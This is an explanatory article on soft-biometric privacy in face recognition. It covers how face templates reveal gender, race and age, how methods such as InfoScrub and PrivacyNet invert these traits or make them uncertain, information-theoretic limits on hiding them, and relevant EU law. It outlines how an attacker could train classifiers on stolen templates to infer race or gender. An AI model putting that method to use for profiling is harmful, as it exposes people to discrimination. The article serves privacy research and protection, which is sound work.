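# Hiding gender, race and age in face recognition while keeping faces matchable

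## What does a face template reveal besides identity?

Face recognition automatically compares face images, either to find out who someone is or to check that they are who they claim to be. Phones use it to unlock, airport e-gates use it to compare a traveller's face with their passport picture, and police forces use it to search for suspects and missing children. In most current systems, a neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, called a template or embedding. The system stores these templates and compares them rather than the photographs themselves.

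A face template is made to tell people apart, but anyone who obtains a set of templates can also train a classifier that predicts gender and race from them with high accuracy, and that can usually tell the young from the old. Researchers call such traits soft biometrics, because they describe a person without uniquely identifying them, and call the attempt to hide them soft-biometric privacy. According to *PrivacyNet* (Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross, 2020), the field dates from 2014, when Othman and Ross blended a face with one of the opposite gender. Software could no longer tell the gender of the result, but a face matcher (a system that decides whether two images or templates show the same person) could still recognise the face.

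### From photograph to template

The software first aligns the photograph so that the face is upright in a standard position, then scales and crops it. The network takes the cropped image and outputs a fixed number of values. FaceNet, a widely used face recognition model, outputs 128. ArcFace networks, named after the method used to train them, usually output 512.

The network is trained on many photographs, each labelled with the person's identity but not their gender, race or age. Training adjusts the network until photographs of the same person give similar lists of values and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. Humans can't read any meaning from these values, and they work only with the network that produced them. An operator who retrains the network therefore has to enrol everyone again, which is why operators seldom do it.

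To compare two templates, the system scales each one to length 1, multiplies the two lists value by value and adds up the products. The sum is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose templates had three values instead of 512, and two photographs of Anna gave (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0). Their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. If a photograph of Beth gives (0, 0.6, 0.8), its similarity to Anna's first photograph is 0 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.48. The operator sets a threshold, say 0.7, and the system declares a match when the similarity exceeds it. Real templates separate people well. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, found that pairs of ArcFace templates from the same person scored 0.74 higher on average than pairs from different people.

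The averages are far apart, but the extremes overlap, because some photographs of one person look unlike each other and some strangers look alike. Every threshold thus produces errors of two kinds. The true match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that the matcher accepts, and the false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that it wrongly accepts. Here is an invented matcher, tried on 1,000 same-person pairs and 100,000 different-person pairs:

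| Threshold | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted | True match rate | False match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 985 | 1,500 | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.30 | 980 | 1,000 | 98.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.40 | 950 | 100 | 95.0% | 0.1% |

At the threshold of 0.25, the matcher rejects 1.5% of genuine pairs and accepts 1.5% of false ones, so its equal error rate is 1.5%. Many papers on hiding attributes report little besides this rate, but few operators would run a system at that threshold. Searching for one face among 10,000 strangers at a false match rate of 1.5% returns about 150 false matches, compared with about ten at 0.1%. Öztürk and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only at false match rates of 1 in 1,000 and below. On IJB-C, a standard collection of faces from photographs and video, their unprotected ArcFace network reached a true match rate of 97.6% at a false match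 rate of 1 in 1,000, and 96.3% at 1 in 10,000.

### Traits that nobody asked the network to learn

*Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) is the broadest early survey of what a face template reveals besides identity. Earlier researchers had recovered head pose, image quality, gender, age and race from templates, as well as the personality traits (impulsive, warm, anxious) that human raters assign to a face. Terhörst and colleagues tested 113 attributes. They computed FaceNet and ArcFace templates for two public collections of face images. CelebA has more than 200,000 images with 40 yes-or-no labels each, and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) has some 13,000 images with up to 73 labels each. For each collection, they trained one network to predict all the labels from the templates alone, and tested it on people who were not in the training data.

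They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each group. If nine people in ten wear no hat, a classifier that always answers "no hat" is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

Terhörst and colleagues also measured how confident the classifier was in each prediction. They ran it 100 times on each template, switching off a different random part of the network each time, and gave a high confidence score when the predictions were strong and agreed with each other. They classed 39 attributes as easily predictable, meaning that balanced accuracy was above 90% on all test faces. Another 35 were predictable, passing 90% only on the half of faces with the more confident predictions, and the remaining 39 were hardly predictable.

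On CelebA, the classifier read gender from ArcFace templates with 98.4% balanced accuracy and from FaceNet templates with 98.9%. It also scored above 90% on baldness, hats, eyeglasses and lipstick for both networks. It did much worse on the shape of the face, with 62% to 63% for an oval face and 61% to 67% for narrow eyes. This is odd because face shape belongs to a person and should help in recognising them, whereas a good matcher should ignore a hat. Terhörst and colleagues expected the opposite pattern and left the explanation to later work.

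The 113 attributes are CelebA's 40 labels plus LFW's 73, so some traits, including gender, are counted twice. Each attribute's class is based on the FaceNet results, which were the better ones. The labels also overlap in what they measure. Hardly any men in CelebA wear lipstick, so a classifier given only a person's gender will do well at predicting lipstick, makeup and earrings. Some of the 39 attributes are therefore probably indirect measures of gender.

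On LFW, a classifier using ArcFace templates reached only 83.9% on gender. It reached between 63% and 74% on separate yes-or-no questions of whether a person was Asian, white or black, where FaceNet templates gave more than 95%. These low scores are weak evidence that ArcFace templates lack the traits, because the classifier may have had too few examples to find them. Terhörst and colleagues suspected this was the reason, since they had discarded about half of the LFW labels as unreliable, and they predicted that more training data would raise the scores.

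The 2026 measurement supports them, though it used a different ArcFace network. Öztürk and colleagues trained four kinds of attacker (classifiers standing in for anyone who wants to infer a trait) on templates from VGGFace2, a collection of about 3.1 million training images. They tested the attackers on collections of other people, using IJB-C for gender and RFW, a set built for comparing racial groups, for race. They call the best attacker's accuracy leakage. On unprotected templates, leakage was 96.0% for gender, where blind guessing gives 50%, and 90.0% for race in four groups, where blind guessing gives 25%. This test was harder than the 2020 one because the attackers were tested on different collections from the one they were trained on.

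The result of this experiment depended heavily on the type of attacker, which matters for every attempt at protection. A logistic regression, which can only draw a flat boundary through the space of templates, predicted gender with 65.1% balanced accuracy. A multilayer perceptron, a small neural network that can draw curved boundaries, reached 95.8% on the same templates. Testing only the logistic regression would have suggested that ArcFace templates reveal fairly little about gender.

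One plausible reason that face templates contain gender and race is that these traits help tell people apart. Two photographs that differ in gender almost never show the same person, so a network that separates people benefits from separating men from women. Mirjalili and colleagues similarly describe gender and race as intricately tied to identity, unlike hair colour or glasses. This does not explain why templates also reveal whether someone is wearing a hat.

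### What the labels measure

All these accuracies measure agreement with crude labels. The gender label has only two values, even for people who are neither men nor women. RFW sorts everyone, including people of mixed descent, into African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian. CelebA labels age only as "young" or not, and LFW uses a handful of life stages from baby to senior.

LFW's labels come from an older classifier, not from the people in the pictures, so a high score for "male" means that the classifier rated the face as masculine. Terhörst and colleagues checked samples by eye to choose the score cutoffs for yes and no, and dropped the faces in between. This probably made the task easier than it would be on an ordinary crowd.

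The biometric literature also uses its terms loosely. Mirjalili and colleagues note that it uses "gender", a social or cultural construct, interchangeably with "sex", a matter of biology, and does the same with "race" and "ethnicity". Öztürk and colleagues write "ethnicity" for the four race groups of RFW. The 96.0% figure is therefore best taken to mean that a classifier can nearly always tell which of two labels an annotator would have given the face. This is still a privacy problem, because a shop or government that wants to sort people by appearance needs nothing more precise. The sorting may also harm the roughly one in ten people whom the race classifier puts in the wrong group.

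### Who could read the traits, and what for

The system's operator is the most obvious party who might extract these attributes from templates. A company that collected faces to open office doors might later want to know the age and gender mix of its visitors, or to advertise to them by group. Terhörst and colleagues use the term function creep for this reuse of data that people gave only for recognition. Protecting templates helps against this only if the operator no longer has the photographs, since classifiers can read gender from a photograph almost perfectly. PrivacyNet belongs to a separate line of research on protecting the photographs themselves.

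A thief who copies the database may get templates without any photographs. The thief also needs labelled examples from the same network, and for a popular network these are easy to make. Pre-trained FaceNet and ArcFace models are free to download, and so are large collections of labelled faces. The thief runs the labelled faces through the network, trains a classifier on the templates that come out and applies it to the stolen ones. The 96.0% and 90.0% are estimates of how well this would work on strangers, that is, on people of whom the thief has no labelled template. (For people whom the thief does know, matching the stolen template against a labelled one gives the answer directly.)

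A partner who receives face templates lawfully, such as a contractor who runs the matching or a second agency that shares a watchlist, can infer gender, race and age from them just as a thief can. Either could learn things that the person may never have disclosed. For example, an account record that holds a name and a template in effect includes the person's race, even if it has no entry for it.

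The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, give hypothetical examples of the harm. In one, a service turns a customer away because software took them to be of a certain race. In another, a display picks its adverts by the viewer's age or gender, which many people would find merely irritating. The technical papers also argue from what an attacker could do, and point to no recorded incident in which somebody mined a stolen set of templates for race or gender. Although the ability to extract these traits is well documented, the lack of documented abuse so far may mean that abuse is rare, or that it is hard to notice, since reading a trait out of a copied file leaves no trace for the person concerned.

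### What the law says

EU law protects data about race more strictly than data about age or gender. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing special categories of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin but not age or gender, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Inferred traits can also count. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a report by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, cites a ruling against Meta in which the EU's Court of Justice held that processing that allows a special-category trait to be revealed is itself processing of special-category data. A face template is also special-category data when an operator processes it to identify a person uniquely, whatever other traits it reveals.

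The EU's AI Act goes further for some traits. Article 5(1)(g) bans AI systems that categorise individual people from their biometric data to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life, even with their consent. The ban does not cover inferring gender or age. It has an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, which the Commission reads as covering researchers who label faces by group to check that a training set is balanced. Another exception covers categorising biometric data in law enforcement.

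The Commission reads the ban as covering software that claims to tell a person's race from their voice, but not software that sorts people by skin colour. It lists systems that estimate the age, gender and ethnicity of each passer-by as examples of categorising individuals, which is one of the five conditions for the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum says the same systems escape the ban because they don't single anyone out. This appears to be a misreading.

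The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and the Act's chapter on penalties since 2 August 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum wrote that no authority had announced enforcement action under the Act's prohibitions.

Biometric categorisation by sensitive traits that escapes the ban falls into the Act's "high-risk" class, which brings duties of documentation, testing and oversight. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027, a date set by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026. The Commission published draft guidelines with the details on 19 May 2026. They are not strictly binding but will influence regulators, according to *AI Act Update* by Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). In its summary of the Commission's guidance, SRD Rechtsanwälte's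 *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* puts categorisation by ethnic origin in the high-risk class. The line between categorisation by race, which is banned, and by ethnic origin, which is high-risk, will be awkward to apply to a research field that treats the two words as synonyms.

The ban applies to people who build, sell or use a system for making the inference, and none of these provisions forbids a template that makes the inference possible. The ban does little to stop someone who steals templates, and it doesn't cover gender or age, so anyone who wants to hide those two has to rely on technical protection.

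Leaving age readable can also be useful, because some websites and shops estimate a customer's age from their face to check whether they are old enough. The customer then doesn't have to show an identity document. A photograph or template that hid age perfectly would be useless for this check. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the Commission's draft guidelines do not class age estimation for this purpose as high-risk, because Article 9 of the GDPR does not cover age. Mirjalili and colleagues designed PrivacyNet to let people choose which attributes to hide, because people may not want to be profiled and some privacy laws let them decide what to reveal. A customer could then hide gender and race but leave age readable.

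## Is it better to make attribute guesses wrong or uncertain?

Uncertain guesses are better if the attacker may find out that the data has been altered. An attacker who knows that a gender classifier is nearly always wrong can reverse its answers and be nearly always right. If the classifier is right half the time, reversing its answers gains nothing. Wrong guesses do protect people against someone who runs an existing classifier and believes the result.

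### Three aims

A method can delete an attribute by removing information about it from the photograph or template, such as the template values that best predict gender. It can invert the prediction by changing the data so that a classifier outputs a wrong value, such as "woman" for a man. Or it can maximise uncertainty by changing the data so that a classifier gives every value about the same probability.

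Researchers often use the same terms for methods that make attribute guesses wrong and methods that make them uncertain. The survey *Privacy–Enhancing Face Biometrics* (Meden, Rot and colleagues, 2021) defines soft-biometric privacy enhancement as removing or suppressing information about traits such as age, gender and ethnicity. Inverting guesses fits this definition badly, because it can leave nearly all the information in place. *Enhancing Gender Privacy with Photo-Realistic Fusion of Disentangled Spatial Segments* (Rot, Križaj and colleagues) does separate methods that cause wrong predictions from methods that cause near-random ones. Its own method blends a face with several generated faces of the opposite gender and favours blends that a classifier rates as about 50% likely to be male.

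If deletion removed everything about gender, no classifier could do better than guess, which is also the ideal outcome of uncertainty maximisation. But deletion changes the data directly, while uncertainty maximisation pushes one particular classifier towards 50%, and a different classifier may still find the trait.

### Counting the bits

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a trait C takes the value c with probability p(c), its entropy is

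H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where the sum runs over all values of the trait. A fair choice between two values has 1 bit of entropy, and a fair choice between four has 2 bits. If nine in ten of a company's staff are men, the gender of a random employee has only 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses "man" is usually right. Even perfect deletion can't hide what an attacker already knows about the group.

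Let R be whatever the attacker sees, such as a protected template or a classifier's answer. The conditional entropy H(C|R) is the uncertainty about the trait that remains, on average, after the attacker has seen R. Mutual information is the difference:

I(C;R) = H(C) − H(C|R).

It is zero if R says nothing about the trait, and equals H(C) if R gives the trait away completely.

Take a database with equal numbers of women and men, so that H(C) is 1 bit. A method has altered the templates so that an existing classifier is wrong 95% of the time, equally often for both genders. When the classifier outputs "woman", the person is a man with 95% probability. The remaining uncertainty is

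H(C|R) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 = 0.216 + 0.070 ≈ 0.29 bits,

so the answers reveal about 0.71 of the possible 1 bit. A classifier that is right 95% of the time reveals exactly as much, because the sum stays the same when 5% and 95% change places.

| Classifier's accuracy | Attacker's accuracy with the better of keeping or swapping the answers | Information revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0.71 bits |
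| 25% | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 40% | 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 75% | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 95% | 95% | 0.71 bits |

An attacker needs very little information to discover the inversion. Suppose they know the gender of three people in the database. A classifier that is wrong 95% of the time will be wrong on at least two of the three in 99.3% of cases, so the attacker can see that its guesses should be swapped. An attacker who has a copy of the protection software can also find the inversion by running it on faces of known gender. Terhörst, Huber and colleagues therefore judge protection against an attacker who knows the method and adapts to it. They take this standard from Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, under which a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, and a fixed inversion has no key.

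The zero in the table covers only the answers of that one classifier. The template may still reveal gender to another, just as the small neural network read it from ArcFace templates far better than the logistic regression did. Öztürk and colleagues put this into a formula using log loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability that an attacker's model gave to the true value. They prove that

I(C;R) ≥ H(C) − log loss

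for any attacker. The gap between the two sides measures how far the attacker's probabilities are from the best possible ones. An attacker who does better than chance therefore proves that the data carry the trait, while an attacker at chance proves nothing.

Inversion looks effective under this formula until the attacker adapts. If the inverted classifier is 95% confident in every answer and wrong 95% of the time, its log loss is 0.95 × 4.32 + 0.05 × 0.07 ≈ 4.11 bits. The bound is then 1 − 4.11 = −3.11 bits, which suggests no leak. If the attacker swaps the labels, the log loss falls to 0.29 bits and the bound rises to 0.71 bits, even though the templates haven't changed.

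### More than two groups

If four racial groups are equally common, race has an entropy of 2 bits. A method that always turns African into Asian, Asian into Caucasian, Caucasian into Indian and Indian into African would make an existing classifier wrong on every face, giving it an accuracy of 0%. But an attacker who knows the swap can undo it and recover all 2 bits, so the method protects race less well than one that reduces the attacker to blind guessing, which is right 25% of the time.

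A more careful method could replace the true group with one of the other three at random. If the classifier outputs "Asian", the person is equally likely to be African, Caucasian or Indian. Ruling out one group reduces the attacker's uncertainty from 2 bits to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so the output reveals about 0.42 bits, and the attacker's best guess is right 33% of the time instead of 25%. With m equally common groups, this method reveals log₂(m/(m − 1)) bits. For two groups this is the full bit, because the method always outputs the other group.

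The small leak for four groups grows if the method draws a new wrong group for each photograph. The attacker can easily collect several photographs of one person, because the protected faces must still match each other, and can rule out every group that appears. Three photographs are enough to rule out all the wrong groups in 22% of cases, and on average it takes 5.5. Drawing from all four groups, including the true one, fixes this. The classifier is then right 25% of the time, and the attacker learns nothing from its answers, however many photographs they collect.

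A similar problem arises when researchers train a network to hide a trait by lowering the probability that a classifier gives to the true value. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, give an example with three categories, the first of which is true. A classifier could output probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5, or 0.33 for each. Training based only on the true category's probability scores these outputs equally, but the first is more informative because its entropy is lower (about 1.46 bits against 1.58). Lowering the true category's probability further makes the classifier more certain about the others, so Roy and Boddeti trained for maximum entropy instead.

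### InfoScrub, from inverted to uncertain

*InfoScrub* (Wang, Orekondy and Fritz, 2020; presented at a workshop in 2021) tries both aims one after the other. It first inverts an attribute in a photograph, then mixes the result with the original until a classifier is unsure.

The first stage starts with an encoder, a neural network that splits a photograph into two parts. One is a short code with a number for each attribute, close to 1 if the attribute is present and 0 if it is absent. The other describes everything else in the picture. To invert gender, the user flips the gender number. A second network, the decoder, uses the flipped code and the other part to compute how much each pixel should change, and the software adds these changes to the photograph.

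During training, additional networks called discriminators evaluate the generated faces. One learns to tell real photographs from generated ones, which pushes the decoder towards realistic faces. Others check whether the attribute has really changed. An ordinary classifier trained only on real photographs works poorly for this, because the decoder learns to fool it with small local edits, such as erasing the bridge of a pair of glasses.

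The usual fix is to keep retraining the classifier on the altered photographs, but this left some inversions half-finished. A single classifier draws one boundary between blonde and other hair, in a region where few real photographs lie. The decoder can stop just past that boundary, where the classifier already outputs a confident "not blonde" although the hair still looks ambiguous. Wang and colleagues therefore used two classifiers, one to judge only removals of an attribute and one to judge only additions. Each learns a tighter boundary, close to real examples of the group the photograph is meant to join, so a half-finished inversion no longer passes as complete.

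They tested the result on CelebA with a separately trained classifier. For gender, the classifier was still right on 45.2% of the inverted faces when the decoder had trained against an ordinary discriminator, 36.5% when the discriminator was retrained along the way, and only 3.8% with the pair. Retraining a single discriminator made the results worse for seven of the ten attributes.

The ten attributes were blonde hair, eyeglasses, heavy makeup, male, no beard, pale skin, smiling, wavy hair, lipstick and young. On average, the classifier was wrong on 84.5% of the inverted faces, compared with 66.0% of faces edited by StarGAN, an earlier image-editing network. Its accuracy on the unaltered faces was 100% for every attribute, even wavy hair, which suggests that the test used only faces it had already classified correctly.

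An attacker who knows about the inversion would find these results nearly as useful as the original photographs. Swapping the gender answers would give about 96% accuracy and reveal about 0.77 bits. The method was much worse at inverting "young", which the classifier still got right on 29.7% of faces. Swapping those answers gives 70.3% accuracy and reveals only 0.12 bits, so the less successful inversion hid more from this attacker.

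The second stage deals with this. No training photographs exist of faces that are exactly halfway between two values of an attribute, so Wang and colleagues build them from the original and the inverted picture. A mixing network chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the new pixel is

λ × original + (1 − λ) × inverted.

If a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the original and 100 in the inverted picture, a weight of 0.6 on the original gives 160. Training rewards weights that make both attribute classifiers output 50% while the face still looks real. In the published examples, the network blends blonde into black hair and puts light makeup on a man. It also learned to change mainly the relevant parts of the face, although the training labels applied only to whole images.

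Wang and colleagues report that the average entropy of the classifier's predictions rose from 0.20 to 0.81 bits, out of a maximum of 1. Averaging their single-attribute results gives about 0.30 and 0.79 instead. They retrained the classifier on blended pairs of photographs, because ordinary classifiers output values close to 0% or 100% even for ambiguous pictures. The entropy therefore depends partly on how the classifier was trained.

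The entropy of a classifier's predictions also differs from H(C|R), the uncertainty left to the best possible attacker, which is what matters for privacy. A classifier could output a 51% probability of "male" for every man and 49% for every woman. Its predictions would have an entropy of almost 1 bit, but anyone who set the threshold at 50% would classify every face correctly.

InfoScrub's results show a milder form of this problem. Its second stage hides gender far better than the first, but the classifier's average probability of "male" was still 62.0% for men and 38.8% for women. An attacker who answered "man" with a probability equal to that score would be right on 62.0% of the men and 61.2% of the women, without training a new classifier. For "young", the average probabilities were 63.0% for young people and 20.8% for everyone else, so the same rule would be right about 71% of the time,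 averaged over the two groups. A classifier trained on the altered photographs might do better.

Wang and colleagues built the method for sharing pictures online, so they judged usefulness by image quality. For the first stage they used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real ones. InfoScrub scored 9.52 and StarGAN 12.52, where lower is better. The researchers did not test whether a face matcher still recognised the people in the altered photographs. A low distance doesn't show that it would, since realistic pictures of different people could also score well.

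### When wrong answers protect

Much of the software that people would use to sort faces already exists, and its users may not know that a photograph has changed. Pushing a face towards the other gender works against such users. The method in *Semi-Adversarial Networks* (2017) brought the gender predictions of the program IntraFace close to random on one collection of faces, and also made a commercial program's predictions much worse.

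Mirjalili and colleagues likewise trained PrivacyNet to make an attribute classifier output a chosen wrong label. Rot, Križaj and colleagues later tested it against DeepFace, a ready-made gender classifier. They measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that a random man gets a higher "male" score than a random woman. A value of 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect inversion. It fell from 0.98 on the original faces to 0.54, so training towards a wrong label led to nearly random answers from a classifier that had played no part in the training. This result is little evidence of how well PrivacyNet would work against a classifier trained on the altered faces, or against an attacker who first tries to undo the changes. In *PrivacyProber*, Rot, Peer and Štruc (2022) restored a considerable amount of hidden attribute information from altered photographs, whichever method had altered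 them.

Inversion can be the better choice for a person when most others leave their photographs unprotected. Suppose that one photograph in ten on a website has an inverted gender, and that a classifier reads the others perfectly. Its answers are right 90% of the time, so the attacker does best to believe them, and is then wrong about exactly the people who used the protection. If those photographs were made uncertain instead, the attacker could spot them by their scores near 50%. Inversion loses this advantage if the attacker can recognise altered photographs, because they can then reverse the classifier's answers for those alone. The advantage is also hard to get for stored templates, since an operator would normally protect the whole database in the same way.

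A wrong label can also do harm. If a shop turns away customers whom its software assigns to a certain race, inversion protects people who would have been assigned to that race but causes others to be turned away. An uncertain result gives the shop no basis for choosing either label.

Someone who wants to read traits today may use a vision-language model, which generates text in response to questions about images, instead of a dedicated classifier. These models' descriptions of a picture often include a person's age, gender and race even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. *PrivMark* (Xing, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) reports that pixel changes designed to fool classifiers with fixed labels do not carry over to such models. Newer methods change the photograph so that the model outputs a refusal. To someone who sees only the reply, this resembles maximum uncertainty, because there is no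 wrong label to swap for the right one.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Who Can See Through You?*) slightly changed the pixels in photographs to make models more likely to give replies such as "Unknown" when asked about a private attribute. Three models answered between 77% and 94% of such questions about the original photographs, and between 14% and 25% after the change. They still answered about nine in ten ordinary questions.

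Xing and colleagues specifically targeted age, gender, race, eye colour and weight. In their best case, mentions of these traits in descriptions fell by 85.9%, but the model's score on general questions about images also dropped, from 60.6 to 45.5. They computed the changes to the photographs using one model, then tested the altered photographs on seven others. Disclosure fell on all seven, by between 2.3 and 36.6 percentage points more than with random noise of the same strength. At the low end of that range, anyone using a different model could still get most of the information.

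## Can a template identify a person without revealing gender, race or age?

A template cannot hide these traits from someone who can tell whose template it is, because knowing who a person is reveals their gender and race. Hiding them from someone who has a stranger's template is possible in principle. The template would have to work like a randomly assigned customer number, which identifies one person but reveals nothing about them to anyone without the customer list. Computing such a template from a face is hard, because the features that distinguish individual faces also differ between demographic groups.

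### Why identity brings gender with it

Let R be a template, Y the identity of the person it belongs to, and C that person's gender. Assume that each person has one gender label, the same in every photograph. The argument then takes three steps:

1. If matching is perfect, the template determines the person, so H(Y|R) = 0.
2. The person determines the gender, so H(C|Y) = 0.
3. The template therefore determines the gender, so H(C|R) = 0.

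Perfect hiding would instead require H(C|R) = H(C), which is 1 bit if women and men are equally common. A template can identify people perfectly and hide gender perfectly only if everyone has the same gender. Öztürk and colleagues conclude from this that removing an attribute always reduces matching accuracy.

The argument also works by degrees. Because Y determines C,

H(C|R) ≤ H(C,Y|R) = H(Y|R) + H(C|Y,R) = H(Y|R).

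A template can't leave more uncertainty about a person's gender than about their identity, so one that leaves a full bit of uncertainty about gender must leave at least one bit about identity.

Hiding gender can require removing only one bit of identifying information. Suppose a firm has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and its software gives each woman the same template as one of the men. Each template then identifies a pair of people, so even a thief with the full list of names would have only a 50–50 chance of guessing the person's gender. Singling out one of 2,000 people takes log₂ 2,000 ≈ 10.97 bits, and the shared templates provide 9.97 of them. Each person would falsely match one of their 1,999 colleagues, a false match rate of 0.05%. Losing this one bit therefore doesn't explain large losses of accuracy. Those come from the difficulty of building such software, which would have to hide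 gender using only the face, for people it has never seen, and still produce nearly the same template from each new photograph of a person.

### Whom protection can still help

Step 1 requires only that a rule linking templates to people exists, and a thief may not have that rule. A thief without a labelled template of Anna can only guess her gender by comparing her template with other people's, and a good method can make that guess unreliable. The leakage figures of Öztürk and colleagues cover only this case.

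The people left unprotected lose less than it seems. To get a labelled template of Anna, the thief would usually run a labelled photograph of her through the same software. The thief can already see her gender in that photograph, so the match reveals only that she is in the database. Names in the database weaken protection more, since a first name often reveals gender. Hiding gender in the template helps most when the database holds no names.

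### Age changes, and so can labels

Perfect matching helps to hide a person's age at the time of a photograph, because an ideal matcher would compute the same template from photographs of Anna at 20 and at 50. But an attacker who identifies her and knows when a photograph was taken can still work out her age from her date of birth.

Real matchers are probably far from this ideal. Many photo collections cover only a few years of each person's life, so they almost never show the same person looking both 20 and 60. Encoding age therefore helps a network trained on these photos tell people apart, just as encoding gender does.

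A person's labels for other traits are not always fixed either. Some people change gender, and annotators may put a person of mixed descent in different race groups in different photographs.

### Strangers from the same group look more alike

Removing gender and race from a template also removes information that face matchers use to tell strangers apart. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020) tested five commercial face matchers on 333 volunteers, who reported their own gender and race. All five gave higher similarity scores to strangers of the same gender and race. A commercial iris matcher, tested for comparison, did not.

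The iris result shows that a biometric template can come close to a random customer number. Iris texture forms partly by chance as the body develops, whereas relatives and people of similar ancestry share facial features. Vemury, Howard and Sirotin (2022), in *Feature Vector Clustering*, report that 80% of false matches in face recognition were between people of the same race and gender, while false matches in iris recognition were random with respect to both. They add that NIST, the US standards institute, found this effect of race and gender in all 138 face recognition algorithms it examined. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches occur even with pristine photographs, mainly because faces are anatomically similar.

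Hiding gender and race could make a matcher less accurate, as a rough calculation shows. In a population of four equally large groups, 25% of random pairs of strangers come from the same group. If these pairs cause 80% of the false matches, each is 3.2 times as likely to match falsely as the average pair. If hiding gender and race made every pair of strangers as easy to confuse as a pair from the same group, false matches would rise 3.2-fold at the same threshold. The operator could raise the threshold to compensate, but the system would then reject more genuine pairs.

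Howard and colleagues also estimated how much of the matchers' scoring depends on these traits. Vendors keep their template formats secret, so the researchers worked from the scores alone. They averaged the scores for every pair of volunteers into a table and split it into 333 patterns, ordered by how much of the variation in the scores each one explained. Some patterns separated the volunteers by gender and race. This grouping accounted for 10% of the variation on average, from 6% for one matcher to 14% for another, and for less than 2% with the iris matcher. (The 2022 slides call the 6% to 14% a share of the face's "information content", but it is a share of the variation in scores.)

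Howard and colleagues then deleted the patterns that showed significant grouping and rebuilt the scores. This narrowed the gap between the scores of strangers from the same group and strangers from different groups, but it also brought the scores of same-person pairs closer to those of strangers. They judged the loss of accuracy to be modest. The result is encouraging but not strong evidence, because each entry in their table is an average of 72 comparisons, and averaging smooths out the unusual photographs that cause most errors at low false match rates.

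### Few bits, but hard to take out

Two genders, four race groups and three age bands make 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 combinations. These carry log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits if all are equally common, and less in a real population. Singling out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits. Someone who knew all three traits would still have about 333 million candidates, so a perfect template could omit these traits and keep most of its power to identify.

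Real matchers have less information to spare. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a match narrows the field by a factor of 10,000, which is about 13.3 bits of information. Gender, race and age could supply up to a third of that.

The bits are also mixed in with the rest of the template, because most facial features vary both between groups and between individuals. Men's noses, for example, are broader than women's on average, but nose width also helps to tell one man from another, so deleting it would lose both kinds of information. Software could instead record how much wider or narrower each nose is than the average for the person's gender. If the averages were 36 mm for men and 33 mm for women, a man with a 38 mm nose and a woman with a 35 mm nose would both be recorded as +2. But if men's noses also varied more in width, extreme values would still suggest a man. The software would have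 to even out such differences for every feature and every combination of features.

The patterns that Howard and colleagues removed held 38% of the variation in scores on average, although grouping by gender and race accounted for only 10%. Most of the deleted variation was therefore between people of the same group, which shows how mixed the information about identity and group is.

Weak traces of a trait can also add up. Suppose that 101 template values each allow a guess at gender that is right 55% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority guess is then right about 84% of the time. A method that removes the trait from the most revealing values but leaves weak traces in the rest may therefore achieve little.

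### How one trait betrays another

A template that hides one trait can still give clues to it through a related trait that stays readable. Suppose that half of a firm's staff are over 50, and that men make up 80% of this older half and 40% of the younger half. Someone who always guesses "man" is right 60% of the time. Someone who reads only the age group from each template, and guesses "man" for the older staff and "woman" for the younger, is right 70% of the time. A template that left age readable for an age check could therefore not hide gender completely in this firm, even if the software removed every direct trace of gender.

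Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, describe the same problem with shopping records, where deleting a customer's age is not enough because their purchases may reveal it. Similarly, a beard or lipstick can reveal gender. How many traits a method has to account for therefore depends on the population, and a method tested on one database may leak more on another where the traits are more closely linked.

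### What general proofs add

Zhao and colleagues prove a lower limit on the errors that result from hiding one chosen attribute. Their theorem covers any task with a yes-or-no answer, and they say that it extends to more categories. For gender, it reads

e₁ + e₂ ≥ ½ (d − √a)²,

where e₁ and e₂ are the task's error rates for women and men. The attacker's advantage, a, is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for perfect inference. The distance d, also between 0 and 1, measures how differently the task's answers are distributed in the two groups. (The formula applies when a is at most d².) If the answers are equally common among women and men, d is 0 and the theorem sets no price on hiding gender.

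Naming people is the opposite extreme. Nobody is in both groups, so d is 1, and with perfect hiding, the two error rates must add up to at least 50%. A simpler argument gives a stricter limit. Software that names the right person also gets the gender right, so if no software can guess gender correctly more than 50% of the time, none can name people correctly more than 50% of the time. The firm with shared templates reaches this limit.

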